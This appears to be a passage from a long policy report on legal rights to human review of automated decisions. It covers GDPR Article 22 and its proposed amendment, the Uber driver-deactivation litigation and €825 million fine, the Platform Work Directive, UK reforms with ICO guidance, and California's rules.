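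Employers can undermine even a well-informed reviewer. In another of the AP's examples, an intermediary that assesses insurance claims tells its software designers and staff not to favour policyholders too often. The staff might have every document they need and still be no help to a claimant. The draft therefore also covers workload, authority, training, monitoring, the layout of the screen and the order in which reviewers see data.

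The AP presents all this as a tool, not a checklist, because some questions will not apply to some processes. The advice is sensible for a willing organisation but less helpful to an applicant trying to prove that human involvement was token, because a company can have good written answers to most of the questions while its staff continue to click "confirm". She would learn more from the monitoring records, if she can get them, than from the policy.

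In the draft, the AP also acknowledges that human reviewers have biases that software may lack and struggle to weigh many factors at once. It therefore does not claim that giving reviewers more to consider always improves the decision.

### The digital omnibus

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU data law. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". An employer with fifty applications could then argue that its software was necessary, as one with tens of thousands can now.

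The Commission also replaced the "right not to be subject" with a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The digital rights network EDRi objected in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions and risked making human intervention a formality. National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, also seem to have had doubts. Their first draft appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. By May they were working on another version, whose recitals restated the right with its exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

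The Council of the EU's draft *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (22 June 2026) kept the Commission's main idea. Its recitals describe a right not to be subject to automated decisions, then add that a company may automate a decision under the contract exception even if a human could have taken it. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) records. Talks with the European Parliament must wait until its members agree their own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. noyb's *Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the package. In mid-November 2026 the proposal was still in Parliament, and the existing Article 22 still applied.

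The proposal would not change the third paragraph, so people would still have the right to human intervention and the right to contest any decision made under the contract exception. A company that can automate openly has less reason to employ a token human, and its customers get an appeal they might otherwise have lost. But customers would also depend much more on that appeal, because the law would prevent fewer automated decisions.

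Another part of the package could make appeals harder to prepare. Companies would have more grounds to refuse requests for personal data if the person wanted the data for a purpose other than data protection, such as evidence for an employment dispute. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute applied the amendments to four past workplace cases, as netzpolitik.org reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. They concluded that workers would have found it harder to get information and that Uber would have been better placed to defend its automated decisions. This was a legal thought experiment, and the institute has a clear interest in the result, but the worry is reasonable because the Austrian phone customer won an explanation through the same right of access.

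### The AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The listed high-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring, education and access to public benefits.

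Article 86 lets a person ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect her in a way she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be solely automated, so she can still ask for an explanation if the employee with 90 seconds per case took part in it. But Article 86 does not give her a right to have anyone decide again.

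| Law | Decisions covered | Explanation | Human review on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with significant effects | Yes, through the right of access | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| Consumer credit directive | Credit assessments involving automated processing | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on a listed high-risk system | Yes | No |

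The AI part of the omnibus package is now law. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates its adoption to 29 June 2026. The new law postponed the duties for listed high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027. A job applicant rejected by software before then has to rely mainly on the GDPR, whose right to contest a decision applies only if the decision was based "solely" on automated processing.

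### Whether the right is worth having

Huq doubts that accuracy or participation can justify a general right to a human decision and would replace it with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". People could enforce this right in court, and it would address due process, privacy and discrimination.

In statistics, a system is well calibrated if its probabilities match events: of the people it gives a 20% risk of default, about 20% default. The attraction is that improving the system helps everybody, including those who would never appeal. Huq also has a good example of what a preference for humans can cost. The city of Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, and dropped it under community pressure in favour of human judgement, which found far fewer. (Pipes, admittedly, have no wish to be heard.)

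Checking calibration can miss individual errors, because a system can be right about a group and wrong about people in it. Suppose a lender gives 1,000 applicants a 20% risk of default, and 200 of them would in fact default, so the score is perfectly calibrated. But 100 of the applicants have a cleared debt still on file, and their true risk is 5%, so they account for only 5 of the defaults. The other 900 account for 195, a risk of about 21.7%. An auditor who checked only calibration would pass this system, and the lender would go on refusing the 100 applicants with cleared debts.

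Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whom a housing programme turned away because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person looked into it and found the mistake. A right to good calibration would have helped her little unless it also let her challenge a false record. Although Huq wants people to be able to sue, proving that a system is badly calibrated requires data on thousands of other people, which no single applicant has.

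The law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl is harsher about Article 22 in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026). He considers the purposes behind the right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it has achieved none of them. He wants lawmakers to protect human agency by other means, with people involved "before, after, and above the loop". In earlier work on management by algorithm, he and his colleagues used these terms for consulting workers before an employer introduces a system, reviewing its decisions afterwards, and assessing its overall effects.

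He has a strong case against Article 22 as it stands. The right took five years to reach the EU's highest court, companies can try to avoid it by adding a human to the process, and it has not protected many people. His claim about dignity is also persuasive where the human's role is a token one, since people don't feel respected by a reviewer who spends 90 seconds clicking through their case. On accuracy, "failed on all counts" goes too far if it is meant to cover human involvement in general. The staff who worked alongside Michigan's unemployment software seem to have caught many of its errors. His own remedy also includes an appeal to a human after the decision. He objects much more to relying on one human at one point in the process than to letting people contest the result.

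In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that the United States should adopt an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules that govern systems as a whole. Much of the article concerns what the right should contain. They distinguish procedures that a law sets out in detail from broad standards that leave the details to companies, and they ask whether the person also has a substantive right, meaning a rule about which decisions are wrong.

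Article 22 is a broad standard with hardly any substance. The US law on credit card billing errors, by contrast, sets out a detailed procedure. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the bank must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. The law also defines what counts as a billing error, so both sides know what they are arguing about. These rules settle several of the questions that Article 22 leaves open, and they show that a company can handle large numbers of disputes if lawmakers tell it how.

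Kaminski and Urban's approach works better for some decisions than for others. Anyone can check whether a customer was charged for a sofa that never arrived, or whether a borrower has already paid a debt. There is no similar test for whether a rejected job applicant would have been good at the job, and a firm deadline for the reviewer may just get her a quicker refusal. The approach also relies on people to appeal, and a deadline doesn't help those who never do.

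## Uber's deactivation of drivers

Uber "deactivates" drivers by shutting them out of its app, which immediately ends their income from it. Two groups of drivers have challenged this under Article 22. Four drivers, three based in Britain and one in Portugal, sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters, over whether its reviewers had done any real work. Three of them won on appeal in 2023. More than 170 French drivers complained to a regulator instead, and in August 2026 their complaint led to a fine of nearly €825 million. The regulator found that nobody had reviewed some of the decisions.

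### The four drivers who sued

Uber messaged each of the four drivers to say that it had deactivated their account for fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, only one of the messages described what the driver had supposedly done. Uber told all four that its decision was final. They went to court in October 2020, claiming that an algorithm had dismissed them. Uber replied that it had acted only after "manual reviews by our specialist team" (The Next Web, 2020).

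According to Uber, software called ERAF used dozens of rules to check for signs of fraud. When it flagged a driver, staff on Uber's operational risk team investigated, and protocols required them to look at facts beyond those the software supplied. Two employees had to agree before Uber closed the account. The process Uber described is a good design on paper, because the reviewers have more information than the software and can clear the driver.

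On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description, ruling that the decisions had followed "meaningful human intervention", in the words of the law firm De Clercq, and so were not solely automated. Two of the drivers still won access to the personal data behind their deactivation, because people have a right to see their own data whether or not a decision was automated. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, the court granted access because Uber had never specified what the two had done wrong, so they could not check whether its data were correct.

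Fifteen days earlier, the same court had found for six other drivers. ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) reports that the judgment described their dismissals as based solely on automated processing. But it was a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant doesn't appear. Uber said it hadn't known about the case and blamed the drivers' lawyers for not following the proper procedure. The judge hadn't heard Uber's side, so the ruling is poor evidence of what Uber's reviewers did.

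### What the Court of Appeal wanted to see

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the district court's finding for three of the four drivers. It held that Uber had not shown the staff's review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers had advised the drivers' lawyer. The court relied on what was missing from Uber's account:

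- Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions about these three drivers.
- The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted them or given them a chance to put their side.
- Uber said that a team in Kraków investigated every fraud signal by hand, but the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a temporarily blocked driver and then decided in the light of the conversation. This detail comes from WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

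The two courts heard much the same description of Uber's review process. The district court accepted it as sufficient, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the process had worked as described in these drivers' cases. The drivers could hardly have supplied that evidence, since Uber held any records of the review. If courts generally took the district court's approach, a well-written protocol would be enough to defeat most claims under Article 22.

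A company might also need to show who its reviewers are, because the European regulators' guidelines call for competence as well as authority (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). Two reviewers who know little about fraud, or about driving in London, may agree with each other and with the software without adding anything to the decision.

The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver in person before the deactivation, which nobody disputed, and the court thought that made real human intervention plausible enough. This seems a rather low bar. An interview, which the other three drivers didn't get, at least lets a driver explain an odd route, but the interviewer might be reading from a script with the outcome already decided.

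### The explanation Uber had to give

The court ordered Uber to explain the automated decisions to the three successful drivers. Uber had to disclose the factors the system considered and their respective weights "at an aggregate level", meaning how much each factor counts in general, not the full formula. The explanation had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision.

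Uber objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters evade its checks. That is a reasonable concern, because a driver who knows how long a detour triggers a flag can take a slightly shorter one. But Uber had used this concern to justify withholding everything. The court thought Uber could protect its secrets by giving a partial explanation, and that refusing to give any was disproportionate.

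Metikoš, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, calls the result a partial victory. The court limited the right to an explanation of the software to solely automated decisions. The interviewed driver therefore had no right to one, even though software had started the investigation. Under this reading, one interview can exempt a company from both Article 22 and the duty to explain its algorithm. Metikoš argues that the GDPR's wording also allows a broader reading, which Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020, and that people need an explanation whenever an algorithm plays a crucial part in a decision.

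Drivers who won in court still had trouble getting their explanation. On 5 October 2023, six months after the appeal ruling, the district court found that Uber had still not complied in the cases of two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. The penalty of €4,000 a day, which had no upper limit, had by then reached €584,000. The fullest account is *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, from the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which backed the claim.

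According to the union, Uber had sent the drivers more information about its human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the profiling or the logic that had flagged them. Uber again argued that the decisions had not been automated. The judge wrote that Uber may have been "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business model. Personnel Today reported that Uber maintained it had flagged the accounts because of "very specific circumstances" and that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

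Nearly three years after going to court, these two drivers still did not have the explanation they needed to contest the accusation of fraud. An explanation alone would not have cleared them, because a proper review might have found that Uber was right.

### The complaint from France

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained on behalf of the French drivers to the CNIL, France's data protection authority, and added to the complaint in 2021. The case passed to the Dutch authority, the AP, because of Uber's Amsterdam headquarters. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered the deactivations, what Uber told drivers and where it sent their data.

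The AP dealt with these subjects one at a time. In December 2023 it fined Uber €10 million for failings in transparency. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), one failing was that Uber offered drivers its guidance notes only in English. In 2024 the AP fined Uber €290 million for transferring drivers' data to the United States. The decision on deactivation came last. The AP announced a fine of €824,990,000 on 21 August 2026. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

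The AP found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer reviews, and deactivated accounts without any human assessment. For suspected fraud, the finding covers temporary deactivation. Reuters reported that the software could, for instance, flag a driver for apparently taking an unnecessary detour to inflate the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. For low customer ratings, the AP found that the software deactivated some accounts temporarily and, if the ratings stayed low, permanently.

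Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*). She wanted a person to review the decisions before drivers lost income, so an appeal afterwards would not have met her demand.

The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver deactivations* (Newman, 2026) reports that drivers received too little information about the reasons to understand or challenge them. *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (PersonalData.IO, 2026) says drivers had no opportunity to appeal. PersonalData.IO is a Swiss association that supported the complainants and helped the drivers obtain their data, and Uber disputes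 its account.

### Uber's defence

Uber's main factual disagreement with the AP is over permanent deactivation, which Uber says it never automated. It says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and a human reviewed any such case before Uber permanently closed the account. It also says its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports Uber's statement that the practices in the decision ended years ago, and the AP agrees that they did.

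Uber's claim that people reviewed permanent deactivations for fraud is consistent with the AP's finding on fraud, which covers only temporary deactivations. But even if the claim is true, it may not help Uber much. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined three permanent deactivations for fraud in which Uber said two employees had taken part, and it classed the decisions as solely automated because Uber could not show that the review was more than symbolic. On low ratings, the AP and Uber contradict each other, and records of who closed each account should show which is right.

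The argument about brief suspensions deserves more sympathy. If a driver seems to be running up false fares, a company has good reason to stop him within minutes and investigate afterwards, and software can suspend him at any hour. But an appeal can't do much about a short suspension. The GDPR gives a company a month to answer a request, so a driver blocked for four days might get his account back weeks before anybody considered his objection, and would still have lost four days' income. He needs a quick human check at the start, or compensation afterwards.

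Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says that in 2021 it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings. This is a fair point, because the GDPR requires regulators to consider how many people an infringement affected. But the figure covers only one year and only low ratings, so it leaves out drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*), so outsiders can't judge whether the number was small. The 171 complainants can't be used as an estimate, because their complaint also covered other subjects. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%.

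Uber said on the day of the announcement that it would appeal, and PPC Land reports that it has since done so. Newman expects the process to take several years. Uber is also still contesting the fines from 2023 and 2024. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled in court or were being challenged.

Even if the fine is upheld, it will not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.IO's founder, Paul-Olivier Dehaye, told Reuters that the group was preparing a class action to seek compensation. The conduct had ended about four years before the AP announced its decision.

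### Appealing without knowing the accusation

Suppose the police close a bridge and a driver has to take a detour, so his trip covers 14 kilometres instead of the predicted 9. Uber's software flags him for the extra distance, and Uber tells him that his account is inactive because of fraudulent activity.

An honest driver accused of cheating can say that he is honest, but so can a driver who did cheat, and a reviewer has no way to tell them apart. If Uber names the trip and says that it was 5 kilometres too long, he may be able to explain that a bridge was closed, which the reviewer can check in a minute. The software lacked this fact, and the driver is probably the only person who both knows it and has a reason to mention it. But he won't mention it unless somebody tells him which trip is in question.

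He also needs to know that software made the decision. Otherwise he may assume that a manager has already studied his record and that arguing is pointless, and he has no reason to think of a right that applies only to automated decisions. PPC Land reports that in a survey the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had the right to ask for human intervention.

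Vague reasons therefore discourage appeals and make reviewers less accurate. In an invented example, Uber wrongly deactivates 1,000 drivers, and 60% of them learn that they can appeal. If 10% of those 600 appeal and reviewers decide 70% of their cases correctly, 42 drivers get their accounts back. If Uber tells the same 600 that they can appeal but leaves out the facts, perhaps only 5% appeal and reviewers, with less to go on, decide 40% of the cases correctly, so 12 drivers get their accounts back. Hiring better reviewers would recover only part of the loss, because they still couldn't consider facts that nobody mentions, such as a closed bridge.

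Uber's worry about fraudsters is weaker when the explanation concerns a single trip, because telling a driver which trip looked wrong reveals much less than publishing the rules and thresholds for every trip. Drivers could still pool hundreds of explanations and work out roughly where the thresholds lie. A company could reduce that risk by describing the suspicious event without giving the exact threshold, and an honest driver would lose little.

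Some decisions may come too often for this kind of appeal. In a 2026 collective claim against Uber, published by Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website, a foundation argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when software sets a driver's pay for each ride and chooses who gets it. A driver might face dozens of these decisions in one shift. Few people would contest a fare that was 40 cents too low, and having a human review them all would cost too much. A challenge to the pay system as a whole is therefore more likely to correct the fares than individual appeals are.

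### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, deals more directly with deactivation. Much of its protection against automated decisions extends to self-employed platform workers. It requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, so a platform could not defend an automated suspension by saying that it was brief.

The directive also gives workers a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. Because of the words "or supported", the interviewed driver in the Amsterdam case would have been entitled to one, even though a human had taken part. The platform must provide a contact person to discuss the facts and reasons with the worker. If it restricts, suspends or closes an account, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

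The worker can then ask for a review of the decision, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, offer compensation. The people who oversee the automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them. The directive also protects them from dismissal for doing so, which would matter to an employee whose manager thought they cleared too many drivers.

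This would be a large improvement for the driver at the closed bridge, who would get written reasons on the day, someone to talk to and a deadline for the answer. But the platform would still review its own decisions, and the directive does not require a fresh review by someone who hasn't seen the software's verdict. The rule that a human must decide also sets no minimum time for each case. A platform could again assign two employees to approve what the software suggests, and a court would again have to find out whether they had done more than that. The directive's article on review also excludes workers who count as business users under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms. That regulation has its own complaints procedure, which some self-employed people may have to use instead.

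Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In August, IO+ described that work as still under way across the EU. A driver generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law gives effect to it, so a driver deactivated in a country that misses the deadline would still have to rely on the GDPR, which applies directly, and any existing national protections. The directive does not apply in Britain, where three of the four drivers in the Amsterdam case were based.

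## New laws in Britain, California and Colorado that rely on appeal

Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a human has to decide before a worker loses an account. Britain is no longer bound by EU law, and since 5 February 2026 it has let organisations leave most significant decisions entirely to software, provided that the people affected can challenge the results. New laws in California and Colorado also provide much of their protection after a decision is made, though on different terms.

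To compare the laws, suppose a woman applies online for a job in a call centre. The employer's software misreads the date format on her CV and records one year's experience instead of five. It scores her 41 out of 100, below the cut-off of 50, and she gets a rejection email that evening. Anyone who opened the CV could spot the mistake in a minute.

The case is invented but the process is ordinary. According to the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), an employer's system may reject an application that scores below a threshold before any human recruiter can look at it. (The ICO, or Information Commissioner's Office, is the UK's data protection regulator.)

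### From a ban to a right of challenge

After leaving the EU, Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law, including Article 22, which banned solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D. The lawyer Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles are not retroactive, so someone rejected by software in January 2026 still has to rely on the old one.

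The UK government's summary, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, describes the result as a "more permissive framework". The government says its aims for the Act's data protection changes include simplifying rules for organisations and encouraging innovation, while keeping high standards of protection. The ICO calls the new arrangement "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

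This is a large change for the call-centre employer. Under the old article, it needed the applicant's explicit consent, a law authorising the automation, or a good argument that it could not fill the job without automating the decision. It now needs none of these unless it uses sensitive data, though it must still have an ordinary legal ground for handling her information.

A right of challenge protects only those who know about it and use it. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the guidance's costs and benefits, cites a government survey in which 91% of adults were concerned that computers would increasingly make important decisions about them without human involvement. This suggests that many people would want to know when the new legal regime applied to them, though it doesn't show which regime they would choose.

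### The four articles

The new Article 22A, in the UK GDPR's chapter *Rights of the data subject*, sets two tests. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. It is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but it required anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

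If a decision meets both tests, Article 22C requires the organisation to have measures that:

- give the person information about the decision;
- enable her to make representations about it;
- enable her to obtain human intervention from the organisation;
- enable her to contest the decision.

These resemble the old safeguards, but they now also cover decisions that a law authorises, so someone whom software refuses a state benefit has the same four protections as a rejected job applicant. (The police have a separate regime. They can withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as national security, if a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.)

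Article 22B keeps something close to the old ban for sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnicity, religion and trade union membership. An organisation can fully automate a decision based even partly on such data only if the person has explicitly agreed to the use of all the data behind the decision, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is also necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. If the call-centre software took account of a disability that the woman had mentioned, the employer would have to meet one of these conditions to fully automate the decision.

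The article also bars full automation where an organisation relies on the Act's new list of "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime. Organisations using that list don't have to weigh their purpose against the individual's interests, so automating the decision as well would leave the individual with very little protection.

Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations stating that particular kinds of human involvement do or do not count as meaningful. The minister could use this power to rule out the employee who approves 300 refusals a day. If the regulations instead classed that employee's involvement as meaningful, everyone he refused would lose the four safeguards. The minister can also add to the safeguards, for example by setting deadlines, but cannot use this power to amend Article 22C.

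### What the regulator expects of a reviewer

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026, and the consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). The guidance's main page, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), says the ICO will finalise the draft after the consultation. Under regulations in force since 12 May, the ICO must also prepare a stricter document, a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) expected the code before the end of the year, and Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still called it "forthcoming" on 9 November.

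The draft distinguishes "human involvement" from "human intervention", which are easy to confuse. Human involvement is a person's part in making the decision, and if it is meaningful, the safeguards don't apply. Human intervention is the review that someone can request after a fully automated decision.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that for human involvement to be meaningful, a person should review every decision while it can still be changed. The reviewer should consider the relevant data and have the training to understand the system and the authority to overrule it. Checking only a sample is not enough, because no human is involved in the other decisions. Designing the software does not count as meaningful involvement either.

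The ICO's standard for meaningful human involvement can be modest. In one example it accepts, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager looks at the data before deciding to issue a warning. The example would be better if the manager also asked why the employee had been late, because the system can't record reasons such as a cancelled train or a sick child.

The draft also excludes some automatic rejections from the safeguards, because the ICO doesn't regard them as decisions by the machine. If an employer asks whether applicants have the legal right to work in Britain, software that removes everyone who answers "no" is only applying a rule that a human has already set. Employers call such questions "kill questions", and some also use them for required skills and qualifications. The exclusion sensibly keeps trivial rules out of the law, but it leaves an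 applicant who ticks the wrong box with no right under Article 22C to have a person correct the mistake, even though it would be among the easiest to correct.

Scoring a CV involves evaluation, so the call-centre applicant is covered. Under the draft, the employer should tell her with the rejection how she can ask for a human, make her case or contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says a general privacy notice cannot replace information about the decision made about her, including the factors behind it and whether outside data influenced it. If the email says that the software counted one year of experience, she knows what evidence to send in reply.

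The ICO generally writes "must" for legal requirements and "should" for what it expects as good practice. It says the employer "must" provide a review that could change the decision. The employer must also respond within a month, or three in some cases, as under the EU's rules. But the ICO says only that her reviewer "should" be trained and qualified, see all the data the software used and consider anything she adds, and that the employer "should" keep a record of how he reviewed the case. An employer can therefore more easily neglect much of what makes a review worth having.

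### Employers who thought a human was deciding

For *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the ICO also studied how employers were using these tools, speaking with more than 30 who took part voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The study was not an audit and did not use a random sample, and it looked at procedures without tracing what happened to particular applicants. Employers willing to discuss their hiring software with a regulator are probably more careful than average, which makes the findings more worrying.

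Most of them thought their software only supported decisions by hiring managers, but the evidence often indicated otherwise. In a case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, software labels each applicant red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button to reject them.

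So within one hiring round, a person can decide some applications while software decides others. A manager weighs the answers of applicants the software rates highly, but only glances at those it rates poorly, who most need someone to catch its mistakes. If our applicant's 41 points gave her a red rating, the manager would never see her dates.

This misunderstanding also deprives her of an appeal. An employer who believes that a manager makes the decisions has no reason to tell her that software rejected her, or to set up a way for her to contest the decision. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* found that employers generally hadn't put the required safeguards in place, probably for this reason. Two offered human review of recruitment decisions, but as a general dispute procedure, because they didn't think they were automating decisions. The ICO's *Key findings* reports that many employers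 had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision, which would be a decent starting point if applicants knew about them.

Even employers who knew they were automating decisions could fail applicants in small ways. One, which used behavioural games to decide whom to interview, had a privacy notice explaining people's rights and an online form for requesting a human, but it never pointed applicants to the notice during the application. Another used a chatbot to conduct first interviews and chose candidates automatically. Its emails told people about the decision and their right to human intervention, which was better than most employers managed, but it had no process for handling requests. A third employer stated in its policy only that screening "may be automated".

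The ICO asked employers how often rejected candidates queried or contested decisions, and they almost always said it was rare. The ICO says it cannot explain why. Some candidates may have thought the rejection was fair, and others may have preferred to move on to another application. But because so few are told that their rejection was automated, the lack of challenges is not evidence that the decisions were right. It also makes faulty software harder to detect. Under the draft guidance, employers should treat frequent reversals as a sign that the software may be faulty, but an employer that receives no appeals will have no reversals to alert it.

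The findings also cast doubt on surveys in which businesses describe their own oversight. The ICO's draft impact assessment reports that 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10% of large firms, said they used automated decision-making in 2024. In separate research on businesses using AI, 84% said they checked its outputs and 2% reported no oversight. The manager with the red, amber and green list could truthfully say he checks the outputs. A survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, found that 37% automated rejections entirely. Zinc's figure covers one activity in one profession, so it isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that 1% is rather low as a guide to how often applicants encounter these systems.

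The ICO now expects employers either to have a human take a meaningful part in each decision about a candidate, or to automate and provide the safeguards.

### The price of each choice

The ICO gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Suppose its software rejects 8,000 of them and a person needs ten minutes to read one properly (both figures are invented). Reading every rejected application would take about 1,333 hours. If the company automates the rejections and 3% of the rejected people ask for a review, it has 240 applications to read, which takes 40 hours, or 400 hours if 30% ask.

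An employer will usually prefer 40 hours of review to 1,333, and the law now allows it to choose the 40. But the saving depends on most people not appealing. Any improvement to the notice that brings in more appeals costs the employer money, so even an honest firm has little reason to test whether applicants understand their rights. A dishonest firm can save even more by having a manager glance at the applications marked red and calling that human involvement.

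The ICO replies that clear explanations save work, because people who understand a decision are less likely to challenge it needlessly. That may well be true of an applicant who learns that she lacked a required qualification. But a clear explanation shows the woman with the misread dates why she should appeal. The employer then spends less time on correct rejections and more on mistaken ones, which is how an appeal system should work, but the total time could still go up.

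Her appeal is also unusually easy to judge. Many of the tools the ICO saw give scores for personality traits, such as being adaptable or resourceful, based on games, written answers or recorded interviews. Suppose the software had instead given her 32 for resourcefulness. She could say she is resourceful and perhaps give an example, but she would have no false record to correct. The reviewer could read her answers and form his own impression, or defer to the score, and nobody would have a good way to tell whether he was right. The four safeguards would give her the same rights in both cases, but they help her much more when there is a false record to correct.

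### California's exchange of an opt-out for an appeal

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisions that bind businesses from 1 January 2027. They cover significant decisions, including hiring, in which software replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A business stays outside them if a human is sufficiently involved, which requires the human to:

- know how to interpret and use the software's output to make the decision;
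- review and analyse that output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

California's test is close to the ICO's, but it is in binding rules, while most of the British detail is in draft guidance. The manager who glances at applicants marked red fails the second part of the test. Like Britain, California sets no minimum time for each case, so an employer could still dispute how long a review must take to count as analysis.

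Where the rules apply, people can normally opt out, which means the business has to make the decision without the software. A business does not have to offer this opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. The reviewer must consider any information the person supplies, and the business must make the appeal easy to use.

The right to opt out and the right to appeal are far from equal. An applicant who opts out never gets a score, so no score can influence the person who reads her CV. If she appeals, the reviewer starts from the software's rejection. Businesses also have to offer the opt-out to everyone at the start, including people the software would have accepted, while only rejected applicants have any reason to appeal. Most businesses with many applicants will presumably find appeals cheaper. Appealing does have one advantage for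 the applicant, since she can see the software's decision before choosing whether to ask for a human.

In hiring, a business may not have to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. Another exception removes the opt-out if the employer uses the software solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A call-centre employer could plausibly claim this exception. Software that is accurate for most applicants can still misread one woman's dates, so a system that meets these conditions could wrongly reject her, and she would have no right under these rules to ask a person to review the decision.

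In Sacramento she would at least find out earlier, because the business has to notify her before it uses the software, and no later than when it collects her information. The notice has to explain how the software works and what her rights are. After the rejection she can ask how the business used the output in her case. If the business has chosen to offer an appeal, it has 45 days to respond and can extend that to 90.

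An applicant who sees California's notice before applying is thinking about her application, and she may not remember the notice two weeks later when she has something to appeal. The ICO's approach of telling people with the decision seems better for appeals. California's earlier notice is still necessary for an opt-out, which is useless once the machine has decided, and an employer could easily give both.

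A separate California law, SB 947, covers dismissals and applies from July 2027. It may help people who already have a job, but not the call-centre applicant, who was never hired.

### Colorado's "commercially reasonable" review

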